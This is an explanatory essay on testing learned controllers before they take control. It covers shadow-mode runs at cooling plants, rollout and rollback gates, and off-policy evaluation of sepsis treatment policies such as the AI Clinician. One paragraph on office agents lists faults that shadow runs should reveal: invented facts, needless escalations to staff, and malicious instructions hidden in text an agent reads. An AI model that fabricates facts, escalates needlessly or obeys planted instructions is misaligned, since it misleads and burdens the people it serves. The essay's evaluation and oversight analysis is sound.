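The claim about winning holds if the simulator is deterministic and the reward is the right one. The challenger achieved a higher reward from that start, which proves that one was possible.

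The claim about losing does not follow, because the challenger may simply lack skill. It learns only from the agent's log, and He and colleagues assume that the agent always takes the same action in the same state, so the log contains only one action for any given state and no evidence about the alternatives. The challenger can improve by copying what the agent did in similar states, or by joining the good part of one run to the good part of another. It is unlikely to discover a strategy that the agent never used, particularly if its training keeps it close to the logged actions.

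Suppose an engineer applied the method to a cooling plant whose incumbent always holds the tower water at 29°C. The log would contain no data on colder water, so a challenger trained on it would probably also choose 29°C and fail to beat the incumbent. The incumbent would look near-optimal even though it wasted energy.

He and colleagues partly concede this, warning that a challenger may be undertrained in states that the safety test explored poorly. They call their counts a "sound-but-not-complete lower bound" on the agent's shortfalls, so a count of zero is compatible with any number of undiscovered shortfalls. They recommend thorough safety testing, but their tests vary the starting states and leave the choice of actions to the agent, so a longer test of the same kind might never try the action that matters.

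To support a claim that an agent is near-optimal, engineers need a reference that doesn't depend on the agent's usual choices. For example, the hourly search that Zhao and colleagues ran in their simulated chiller plant included settings that the existing rules never used.

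## Running the learned controller in shadow mode

A simulator contains only the faults and weather that somebody built into it. Engineers can test an agent on a real plant, without letting it control the equipment, by running it in shadow mode. The agent receives live inputs and makes decisions, which software records, but only the existing controller acts on the plant. Shadow mode is good at exposing faults in how the agent is connected to the plant, but it gives much weaker evidence of how well the agent would perform in control.

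### One decision cycle

At a cooling plant with a decision every five minutes, a shadow run could work like this:

1. Software takes one snapshot of the sensor readings, with the time of each reading, and sends it to both controllers.
2. The incumbent chooses an action and the plant carries it out. The agent also chooses, to the same deadline, but has no connection through which it could command the equipment.
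3. Software logs both actions, the snapshot, the version of the model, the time the agent took, and its predictions of energy use and temperature.
4. Software puts the agent's action through every check it would face in live use, including the building management system's own, and logs each failure.
5. Engineers compare the actions command by command, drop mismatches that don't count (such as random exploration), and sort the rest for review.
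6. After a period fixed in advance, they apply a written rule to decide whether the agent may take limited control.

In step 5, reviewers should first see the actions that failed a safety check, then those with the largest predicted effect on energy or temperature. They also need a random sample of the rest, because the predictions used for ranking may be wrong. Ideally, they would judge each pair of actions without knowing which controller chose which. If the incumbent is a human operator, the agent's choice has to stay hidden until the operator has decided, because the operator may otherwise follow it and inflate the agreement.

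The cooling agent mostly considered actions close to the plant's last settings, and in a shadow run the incumbent chooses those settings. The agent therefore starts from the incumbent's position at every step and never completes a gradual change. Suppose the incumbent holds the tower water at 29°C, while the agent's target is 24°C but it can move only one degree per five-minute step. The log will contain 288 recommendations of 28°C a day. With a tolerance of one degree, none of these will count as a disagreement, although the agent would reach 24°C within half an hour if it were in control.

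### Faults in the live connection

Offline tests use stored data, which somebody has usually cleaned. On a live feed, a sensor can freeze at its last value for an hour, and the database may not get the correct readings until later. An agent that decides in 40 seconds on a workstation may take 90 on the plant's network and miss a one-minute deadline. A model trained on Fahrenheit readings may receive Celsius, which would probably cause a large disagreement between the two controllers at the first decision.

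A frozen sensor is harder to notice, because two controllers that read the same stale value may well agree. Software should therefore check the age of every reading, even when the controllers agree.

Stored data can also contain information that nobody had at the time. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts which tenants facing eviction will use homelessness services. In early tests, a strong predictor was whether the age on a person's record was an estimate. The county overwrote ages in place, so a known age could mean that the person had used a social service after the supposed date of the prediction. The team caught this leak early, but ran the model in shadow mode to rule out others, since live data can't include records that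 don't exist yet.

Companies face similar problems when they give office work to agents built on language models. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized firms, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for a first agent. It lists problems that shadow mode should reveal, including missing data, invented facts, fragile links between systems, needless escalations to staff, malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads, and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. If a clerk fixes the same wrong customer number every morning, that repair is part of the incumbent process, and an agent that reads the raw record will get the wrong number.

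### What a shadow run adds to sandbox tests

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured how many faults a shadow run catches after offline testing, using a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They wrote new versions of the arm's skills, some sound and some with planted faults, and tested each in a sandbox, an isolated environment with standard tasks and added disturbances. They then ran new versions beside the version in use, on the same inputs. Of all detections of regressions (ways in which a new version was worse than the old one), 60% came from the sandbox and 40% from the shadow runs.

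The table gives average detections per run, over five runs with different random seeds. Qin and colleagues don't state how many stalls were found only in shadow mode, so the figure here is the one that gives shares of 60% and 40%.

| Regression | Found in the sandbox | Found only in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drifting towards or past policy limits | 24 | 17 |
| Stalls | 18 | about 7 |
| Weaker recovery after a failure | 6 | 0 |
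| Unstable repeated attempts | 0 | 8 |

The 40% share overstates how much shadow mode helped to stop faulty versions. It represents about 80 detections, and the experiment's screening test had 24 faulty versions per run, so a single faulty version could account for several detections. Qin and colleagues estimate that removing the shadow stage would reduce the share of faulty versions stopped from 75.0% to 66.7%, or by two versions in 24, and raise the share of activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour from zero to 6.2%. They calculated these figures from recorded data. A partial rerun agreed to within two percentage points, and they leave a fuller one for later work.

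The "live" inputs were simulated too, and the team acknowledges as a weakness that it designed the planted faults around the properties its checks measure. Two versions can't drive one arm, so the new version ran in a parallel simulator, where its actions had consequences. Shadow runs at a cooling plant would lack this advantage. A log of unexecuted commands could not have exposed the eight cases of unstable repeated attempts, because a robot tries again only after an attempt has failed. These cases were the only kind of regression that the sandbox missed entirely.

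### A shadow run scored against what happened

Vajiac and colleagues ran the homelessness model in shadow mode on real people. Allegheny County gives rental assistance to eligible tenants who apply, roughly in order of application. The model ranks everyone facing eviction, whether or not they have applied, by their risk of using homelessness services in the next 12 months. Its list has 100 names because the county can help about 100 people a month. In September 2022, the team produced one list from the data available at the time. The county kept allocating assistance as before, and the team waited a year.

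Of the 100 people on the list, 22 used homelessness services. The average in tests on past data had been 20, and the rate among all tenants facing eviction was about 2%. Only 12 people on the list received rental assistance, and four of them still used homelessness services. Another 17 became homeless within the year without having asked for or received help.

A shadow run could test the predictions here because they were about what happens if the county doesn't intervene. The county made no payments for 88 of the 100 people, so the following year was a fair test for them. Payments for the other 12 may have prevented some homelessness, in which case 22 is an underestimate.

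But the run couldn't show whether paying these people's rent would have kept them housed. A rent payment may be enough for a tenant at lower risk, but one with a long history of homelessness may need much more. The model relied heavily on such histories. In past data, it identified 55% of the people who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. In one group of tenants the team examined, over 80% of those who received assistance had never been homeless. The two lists therefore overlap little because the two processes reach different people, and it isn't obvious that the county should give up one group for the other.

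The shadow run is also too small to show that the county needs machine learning. In past data, ranking tenants by how recently they had used homelessness services found 15 future users per 100 names. The shadow run found 22 in a single list of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 31%. It would have been a better test to produce the simple ranking on the same day and follow both lists.

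Vajiac and colleagues were planning a randomised trial to find out whether assistance works for the people on each list. In principle, the county would draw up one list with each method and choose at random who on each list gets help. Withholding money from eligible applicants is hard to justify, so they also considered comparing people who happened to call when funds were available with people who called when there were none.

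### What happens when the agent is in charge

In a cooling plant, each decision affects the state in which the next one is made. A shadow run omits those effects, because nobody carries out the agent's action. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, stated in an early form, gives a precise account of what is missing:

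V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = [1/(1 − γ)] · E[A^π(s, a)]

The average E is over states s drawn from d^π′ and actions a that the agent chooses in them. The terms are:

- π is the incumbent's policy and π′ is the agent's.
- V^π(s₀) is the expected total reward from following π from the starting state s₀. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.
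- A^π(s, a) is the advantage of action a. It equals Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the gain or loss from taking a once in state s and then handing control to the incumbent.
- d^π′ is the share of time the agent would spend in each state if it were in charge, with later visits discounted by γ in the same way.

The advantage of one action equals, on average, the reward it earns, plus γ times the incumbent's value for the next state, minus the incumbent's value for the current state. If we discount these advantages and add them up over a run with the agent in charge, each value after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The sum is then the agent's total discounted reward minus V^π(s₀). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets this out in full. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) writes the difference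 as the expected sum of discounted advantages along the agent's own runs, an equivalent form that is easier to use in a small example.

A shadow log doesn't provide either part of the right-hand side. It covers the states the incumbent visits, which can differ from those the agent would visit, d^π′. It also doesn't show what would have happened after an action that only the agent chose, so the advantage has to be estimated from a model or from logs in which the incumbent sometimes took that action.

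### A two-step example

Suppose a plant's controller makes two decisions a day, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and γ is 1. The incumbent and the agent make the same choices on 95 days in 100. The other five days are hot. On those mornings the incumbent spends $10 to fill a tank with cold water, which then cools the building all afternoon at no further cost. The agent leaves the tank empty. On a hot afternoon with an empty tank, the incumbent would run every chiller, at a cost of $30. The agent would run too few, and the owner would owe tenants $1,000.

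The shadow log for 100 days contains 200 decisions and five disagreements, all on hot mornings, so the agreement rate is 97.5%. In the afternoons the tank is full because the incumbent filled it, and the agent handles a full tank correctly, so the log contains no case of the agent's dangerous mistake.

When the agent is in charge on a hot day, there are two advantages to add. If the agent skips the morning filling and the incumbent then takes over, the day costs $30 instead of $10, so the morning's advantage is −$20. Running too few chillers in the afternoon costs $1,000 instead of the $30 it would cost under the incumbent, so that advantage is −$970. The sum is −$990, which matches the difference between the two controllers' costs for the day ($1,000 and $10).

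| Method of comparison | Estimated result of switching, over 100 days |
|---|---|
| Immediate cost of each logged choice | Saves $50 |
| Exact advantages, in the states from the shadow log | Loses $100 |
| Exact advantages, in the states the agent would reach | Loses $4,950 |

Even perfect knowledge of the advantages in the logged states would have missed 98% of the loss.

No agreement rate short of 100% rules out a large loss. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), a standard bound that *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) states in its preliminaries. For γ = 0.99 the maximum is 100, so the first step carries 1% of the total weight. Yet a single disagreement at that step could send the plant into a state from which it never earns reward again, even if the agent agrees with the incumbent from then on. Complete agreement in every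 state the incumbent can reach would guarantee equal results, but it would also leave little reason to buy the agent.

### Letting the agent take a few of the decisions

Rare disagreements can also be where all the benefit lies. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, trained an agent to move a point across a square to a goal, usually with a wall somewhere on the square. The incumbent, a simple rule, headed straight for the goal and got stuck whenever the wall was in the way. The agent and the rule each proposed an action at every step, and one of two methods chose between them:

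- The agent produced an extra number between 0 and 1, and took control when it exceeded a threshold.
- The software compared the agent's estimated action values for the two proposals and carried out the agent's only if its value was higher.

With both methods, the combined controller used the rule's action in over 90% of steps and still reached the goal more often than the rule alone. In the plotted example, the agent took over mainly behind the wall, then returned control to the rule. An agent trained with the same algorithm but without the rule's help, and rewarded only for reaching the goal, learned nothing useful.

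Gassert and Althoff call this training in shadow mode, but an agent that sometimes acts is already in limited control. Acting lets the agent learn things it couldn't learn in a true shadow run. If it overrates an action, the software carries the action out, and the worse-than-expected result corrects the estimate.

Under the second method, the value estimates started out random, so the agent took more of the early steps, when it knew least. In the simulation, a move that would have hit the wall left the point where it was, but a real robot or chiller would need safety checks between the agent's choice and the equipment. Under the first method, with a reward only at the goal, the agent learned to leave every decision to the rule until Gassert and Althoff penalised proposals that were far from the rule's. The task was also very small, and they used only five random seeds.

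### Promotion by agreement

An agreement rule lets the agent advance once it matches the incumbent in, say, 95% of cases. Such rules are easy to apply because nobody has to wait to see how the decisions turn out. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared by people and AI agents, has three stages. In shadow mode, nobody receives the agent's output. In trial mode, people may receive it, but someone reviews every result. In production, local policy decides how much review is needed. Before an agent is promoted, the protocol recommends measuring how often it agrees with human decisions, along with overrides, incidents, delays, costs and the stability of performance across shifts and teams. It sets no thresholds, because these depend on the field.

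A rule that requires agreement with the existing controller favors a learned controller that copies it, except on limits that protect equipment. Allegheny County's model would have failed any demanding agreement rule, because only 12 people on its list received assistance. A program that copied the county's waiting list would have passed with 100% agreement.

Easy cases also inflate the agreement rate. If the right action is obvious in 94% of states, an agent that handles only those correctly can reach 95% by guessing right in one-sixth of the rest. When the agent would replace human operators, engineers should also measure how often two operators agree on the same case. If they agree 85% of the time, a 95% threshold would require the agent to copy one operator's habits.

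### Promotion by prediction

Under a second kind of rule, the agent's model passes if it correctly predicts what happens next. During a shadow run, software could compare the cooling model's predictions for the incumbent's actions with the readings 15 minutes later. This rule doesn't penalise an agent for choosing different actions from the incumbent's, and it is the one the county's model passed.

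The model's score should be compared with that of a simple forecast. In Allegheny County, predicting that nobody will become homeless would be right for about 98% of tenants. In a plant, predicting "the same as the last 15 minutes" is hard to beat on a mild afternoon. A model can also score well without capturing the effects of commands. Some early versions of the cooling model predicted no change in energy use when a command changed. If the incumbent rarely changes its settings, such a model could still forecast accurately from weather and load. Separately scoring the predictions made just after the incumbent changes a setting can help expose this problem.

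The model's accuracy on the incumbent's actions doesn't fully carry over to the agent's, because the agent picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use, which is often one whose energy use the model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 kW. On average, the action with the lowest prediction will use about 16 kW more than predicted. Errors on similar actions tend to be correlated, so the real effect would be smaller. A shadow run can't measure this effect, because the model had no part in choosing the incumbent's actions.

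Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use measured outcomes to prepare a different kind of controller for live use in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From*. Their controller decides where a language model in training should make extra attempts at a task, how many, and how varied they should be. At first, a simple heuristic chooses where to add attempts, and the controller learns to predict how much each choice improved the training signal. The controller then takes over, acting only where it predicts enough benefit, and keeps learning. As in a plant, only the chosen option produces a measured result. The controller's theoretical guarantee assumes that the data include enough exploration of the alternatives, which an existing controller with fixed settings would not provide.

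### Moving to limited control

A reasonable promotion rule would require the agent to meet every deadline, fail no hard safety check, and predict the results of the incumbent's actions better than a simple forecast does. Reviewers should also be able to explain every serious disagreement they find between the two controllers. The shadow run must cover the conditions in which the agent will work, so a three-week run in April isn't enough to approve it for August.

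Even then, the evidence supports only a small first step. Engineers could let the agent act for an hour at a time, with an operator watching, in states where its choice is close to something the incumbent has already done. This would provide results for the agent's own actions in states that those actions produced, which the shadow log lacked. If the results match the agent's predictions, the engineers can widen the range and eventually measure savings by alternating the two controllers day by day.

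A strict gate can reject sound versions as well as faulty ones. In one experiment, Qin and colleagues used gates that stopped every faulty version, and they report "false-accept" rates of 54% to 64%. Since no faulty version got through, these rates presumably refer to sound versions that the gates rejected, and Qin and colleagues discuss them that way. If so, the gates rejected more than half of the sound versions, and the strictest settings, for robots working near people, rejected the most.

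Limited control also depends on being able to return control to the incumbent. Qin and colleagues disturbed upgraded versions after activation, for example with sensor noise and delays, and then tried to restore the previous version. They succeeded in about 80% of attempts, but in a simulator that can reset the arm instantly. A chiller that has shut down may need to stay off for two hours, so engineers should practise switching back to the incumbent under a heavy load before the agent makes its first live decision.

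## Comparing with logged human decisions: the case of sepsis treatment

Hospitals can't try out an unproven treatment policy on seriously ill patients the way operators can hand a chiller to a new controller for an hour, so researchers compare learned policies with records of what doctors did. The records cover tens of thousands of patients and include whether each one survived. But as in a shadow run, they don't show what would have happened if the agent's choices had been followed where they differed from the doctors'.

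Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis affects over 1.7 million US adults a year, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as giving fluid until it stops helping, then adding vasopressors if blood pressure is still too low. The right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed, so there is no agreed answer against which to judge the decisions of either the doctors or an agent.

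### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and four colleagues published the AI Clinician, a learned policy for choosing doses of these two treatments. Its training data came from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They built it in four steps:

1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, and summarise the vital signs and laboratory results in each block.
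2. Sort the blocks into 750 clusters of similar measurements. Each cluster is a state.
3. Divide the doses of each drug into five levels: none, and four bands that each cover a quarter of the non-zero doses that doctors gave. Two drugs with five levels each give 25 possible actions.
4. Give a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. From the recorded moves between states, calculate which action in each state leads to the highest expected reward.

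The incumbent is a large group of doctors, who often treated patients in the same state differently. Their policy π(a | s) is therefore a set of proportions for each state, such as 60% giving no vasopressor and 15% giving a low dose. The AI Clinician recommends one action per state. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and low doses of vasopressors for more patients.

The dose bands also determine which differences in dose count as disagreements, and they do this badly for the highest doses. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) give the highest fluid band as anything over 240 millilitres an hour. A doctor who gives 250 is therefore counted as agreeing with one who gives 600, but disagreeing with one who gives 235.

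### Options taken from the doctors' habits

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the agent could choose only actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

In the remaining 237 states, the recommended action accounted for 5% or less of clinicians' decisions. The 17,083 patients had about 14 blocks each, or some 330 decisions per state, so 5% of the decisions in an average state is about 16. "Fairly often" therefore overstates how often clinicians chose some of the recommended actions.

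There is a good safety reason for the limit. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained agents on similar records and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The data contained almost no results for minimal treatment to compare with these deaths, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher.

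This limit prevents the agent from discovering a treatment that doctors rarely use, however good it is. Checking which of the doctors' actions the agent may not take is also an almost worthless test for over-constraint, because the limit was defined by the doctors' common actions and so always allows them. Like the methods that infer constraints from behaviour, the limit doesn't distinguish a dose that doctors avoid because it is dangerous from one they avoid out of custom.

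A rare action may also be the right one for a few patients in a state. Festor and colleagues give the example of one kind of brain haemorrhage, for which doctors may raise blood pressure far above normal. If the 750 clusters mix these patients with others, the filter could remove the treatment they need.

An agent can also disagree with doctors because it has too few treatments to choose from. When Gottesman and colleagues let an agent decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than the doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only care it could give. The excess disappeared once the agent could also give fluids and vasopressors. A reviewer who saw only the first agent's decisions might have concluded that doctors were intubating too few people.

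### The misleading U-curve

One way to judge a learned policy from records is to check whether patients did better when their doctors' decisions happened to match it. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues did this for two neural networks in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017). For every four-hour block, they subtracted the dose the doctor gave from the dose the network recommended. They grouped the blocks by this difference and plotted the share of patients in each group who died in hospital.

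Mortality was generally lowest where the difference was zero and higher on either side, so the plot is U-shaped. Raghu and colleagues took the low point as evidence of "the validity of the learned policy". The argument is appealing because the plot seems to show that patients die more often the further their doctors depart from the agent's advice.

Gottesman and colleagues then drew the same plot for two clearly bad policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave any treatment. Both produced the same kind of curve as their learned policy, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

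The main reason is that doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. Suppose a drug has no effect. Doctors give none to mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die, and a large dose to very ill patients, of whom 35% die. If the policy never treats anyone, the difference between its dose and the doctors' dose is zero for the first group and large for the second. The plot will show mortality rising from 10% to 35% as that difference grows, even though the drug had no effect.

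The plots for other policies look similar to the plot for no treatment because of how the dose levels are spaced. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the four lowest levels are close together. Suppose the typical doses in the five levels are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 30 units, and a very ill patient received 30. A recommendation of 0 puts this patient at −30 on the plot, and a recommendation of 4 puts them at −26, nearly the same place. A policy that picks a level at random will choose one of the four lowest 80% of the time, so its plot will mostly match the plot for no treatment.

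This explains the side of the U where doctors gave more than the policy recommended. The no-treatment policy has only that side, because doctors can't give less than a zero dose. The other side consists of patients for whom a policy recommended a very large dose and the doctor gave much less. If a policy recommends its top dose mainly for very ill patients, mortality on that side will also be high whatever the doctor does. Raghu and colleagues warn that their results are less reliable where the recommended and actual doses differ greatly.

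The 2017 results gave reason for caution because the two methods of evaluation favored different networks. The network with the lower estimated mortality (11.2%, against 13.9% for the doctors) produced no U-shaped curve for fluids. Mortality fell as the recommended dose rose relative to the dose given, which is roughly what severity alone would produce. Raghu and colleagues concluded that this network had learned a weaker policy for fluids.

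Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote the 2018 warning about this plot, yet the AI Clinician's evaluation that year included a version of it. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues point out a further flaw in that version, which averaged the dose gap over each patient's stay. A patient who got one litre more than the policy recommended and later one litre less would count as having followed it exactly. They offered a plot of the total absolute gap instead, but a total also grows with the length of the stay, and sicker patients may stay longer.

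Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the plot for a newer model. They found that mortality was mostly lower when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones, and wrote that this demonstrates the model's validity. Their model chose exact doses rather than dose bands for most drugs, which removes the problem of crowded levels but doesn't address illness severity.

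Anyone who publishes such a plot should include the curves for random treatment and no treatment. If the learned policy's curve looks like those curves, the plot is not evidence for the policy. Comparing only equally ill patients would also help, but only as far as the records measure how ill they were.

### Reweighting patient histories

Off-policy evaluation is the more formal approach. It estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced, and its basic tool is importance sampling. As before, let π be the incumbent's policy and π′ the agent's. For N patients, the estimated value of the agent's policy is

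V̂(π′) = (1/N) Σₙ wₙRₙ

where Rₙ is the total reward for patient n, and the weight wₙ is a product over all the decisions in that patient's stay:

wₙ = Πₜ [π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)]

If the agent would have been three times as likely as the doctors to produce a certain history, that history counts three times. With enough data, the estimate is right on average if the states include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

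If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, π′ is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. Because the weight is a product over all the steps in a stay, one disagreement makes it zero, and the patient drops out of the estimate. If doctors agree with the agent with probability p at each step, independently, a stay of T steps has a nonzero weight with probability p^T. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, with an average stay of 13 steps. If every stay were of average length, this would give the following numbers.

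| Agreement at each step | Chance that all 13 steps match | Expected matches among 3,855 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 1,979 |
| 90% | 25% | 980 |
| 70% | 1% | 37 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.5 |

An agent that disagrees with doctors in half of its decisions would leave no patients whose records could be used to evaluate it. In the real data, an average of only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

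The 25 patients don't count equally either, so a handful of them can decide the result. A patient's weight is 1/0.3⁴, or about 123, if doctors chose the matching action 30% of the time at each of four steps, but only 16 if they chose it 50% of the time.

Researchers can reduce the variance of the estimate in several ways. Weighted importance sampling, for example, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, but this introduces some bias. Gottesman and colleagues tried two unweighted methods and two weighted ones. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, far outside the possible range of −100 to +100. One weighted method rated never treating anyone above every other policy. The only histories that match this policy belong to patients who needed neither drug, and these patients usually survive.

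Estimates that use a model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes vary less but are not necessarily more accurate. The model-based estimates for the learned policy reached about 70 points. With a 5% discount per step, saving every patient after an average stay would be worth only about 51 points (100 × 0.95¹³). A score of 70 would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall by nearly half.

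### Different policies from the same data

It is worth checking whether an agent retrained on the same data would choose the same treatments before asking whether it or the doctors are right. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 clusters five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering, and learned a policy from each result. On average, the four later policies chose the same treatment as the first in 26% of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

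Policies choosing at random among 25 actions would agree 4% of the time, so these policies had something in common. But if an agent chooses differently from a doctor, and three out of four agents trained the same way also choose differently from that agent, the difference from the doctor may be due more to the clustering than to the doctor's decision. Some of the mismatches would be between neighbouring doses and matter little. The experiment also used far fewer clusters than the AI Clinician's 750, so its figure doesn't apply directly to that system.

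The AI Clinician's developers did address this problem. They learned a policy from each of 500 clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*). Using the lower bound penalises policies whose estimates are very uncertain, but it doesn't fully correct for picking the best of 500, because the chosen policy is still likely to be one whose estimate is too high by chance.

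The other 499 policies could have been useful for reviewing disagreements. If 450 of them recommend less fluid than the doctor gave, a specialist has a reason to look at the case. The disagreement probably doesn't need explaining if their recommendations are scattered across the 25 actions. Even agreement among the policies would not prove the doctor wrong, since all 500 came from the same records and could be affected by the same gaps in them.

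### A critique of the AI Clinician, and the reply

In early 2019, Jeter, Josef and two colleagues published a critique in which they questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment. Komorowski and colleagues quoted and answered the critique's main points that March.

The critics found that, in most of their runs, weighted importance sampling gave a higher value to a policy of giving no drugs than to the doctors' own policy. They argued that the bias behind this result also favoured the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues accept that the method uses only the healthiest patients to evaluate the no-drug policy. They deny that this problem affects the AI Clinician, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They add that the doctors' policy received the lowest value of the three, even though it is closer to giving no drugs than the AI Clinician's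 policy is.

This part of the reply isn't convincing. The doctors' policy matches every history in the records, including those of sick patients, so its estimate has no such selection and can't show how selection affects the other estimates. Even if an agent often prescribes vasopressors, the few patients whose whole treatment matched its advice can still determine its score. Reporting how many patients carried most of the weight, how ill they were and how long they stayed would settle the question.

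The reply is stronger on other points. The critics had tried to reproduce the results with their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Leaving out everyone else removes the decision about whether to start a drug, which is one of the hardest in sepsis care. The critics also showed a single patient whose recommended doses looked wrong, but one case proves little, particularly when it comes from a different model.

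They also objected that nearly two thirds of the patients received no vasopressors and so did not need the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues answer that this treats doctors' decisions as the gold standard, when the purpose was to find out whether doctors should be doing something else. They cite a randomised trial in which giving vasopressors earlier brought shock under control more often. The answer is fair, but it is in some tension with their claim that the agent is safe because it recommends only what doctors often do.

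Komorowski and colleagues report that their model of patients closely reproduced the doctors' results. Simulated patients under the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This is a useful check, but as in a shadow run, the model's accuracy on the doctors' actions doesn't fully carry over to the agent's.

The two sides hardly differed on whether the system was ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues call it a proof of concept, concede it may have learned some wrong decisions, and say it needs prospective testing. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, still describes most of the evidence on this use of AI as retrospective.

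### Testing both sides against stated hazards

Another approach is to list decisions that are almost certainly bad and count how often the learned controller and the clinicians each make them. Festor and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, worked with expert clinicians to define four such hazards. Two of the hazards involve central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

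| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points | Doctors' unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

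Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079, or about 7% fewer. It did better on three of the hazards, and the difference on the third row of the table was not statistically significant. But the significance test treats every decision as independent even though each patient contributed many, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

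Some of the doctors' choices may not have been mistakes. The patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill otherwise, and their doctors may have decided to tolerate it. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment, but they expect that some remained. The hazards are still a better standard than agreement with the doctors, because by that standard either the doctors or the controller can be wrong.

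Festor and colleagues then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. The number of unsafe decisions fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure. A larger drop would have been reassuring, since the penalty targeted exactly what the test measured. The drop may have been limited partly because the agent's states are coarse. If one state includes patients with very low and slightly low blood pressure, the agent must recommend the same dose for all of them.

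The same paper shows how unreliable the value estimates are. It gives the original agent a value of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale still runs from −100 for death to +100 for survival, 99.5 means that almost every patient would live. More than a fifth of the patients in the records died, and it is hard to believe that any change in fluids and vasopressors would have saved nearly all of them.

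### Asking other doctors for their own doses

Records contain one doctor's decision per moment, so they can't show whether a colleague would have done the same. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) examined this in a small pilot, reported in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. Three senior intensive care doctors looked at the records of 10 patients and entered the doses they would give and how uncertain they were. Li and colleagues compared these answers with the dose in the record, the AI Clinician's dose and the dose from their own newer agent. The doctors did not rate the agents' recommendations directly.

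The most useful result is the share of decision points at which a dose fell outside the range of all three doctors.

| Source of the dose | Fluids | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor in the record | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| AI Clinician | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Newer agent | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Including the recorded doses was useful because they show how much doctors differ from each other. For fluids, the AI Clinician's doses were no further from the three doctors' choices than the recorded doses were. For vasopressors, they were clearly further away. This fits the AI Clinician's known tendency to give these drugs to more patients, but it doesn't show who is right, since three doctors with the same training may share a habit. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of just 30 decision points, in which case the gap between 23.3% and 3.3% would be seven cases against one.

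An agent could also score well simply because the doctors were unsure, since a doctor who enters a wide range will accept almost any dose.

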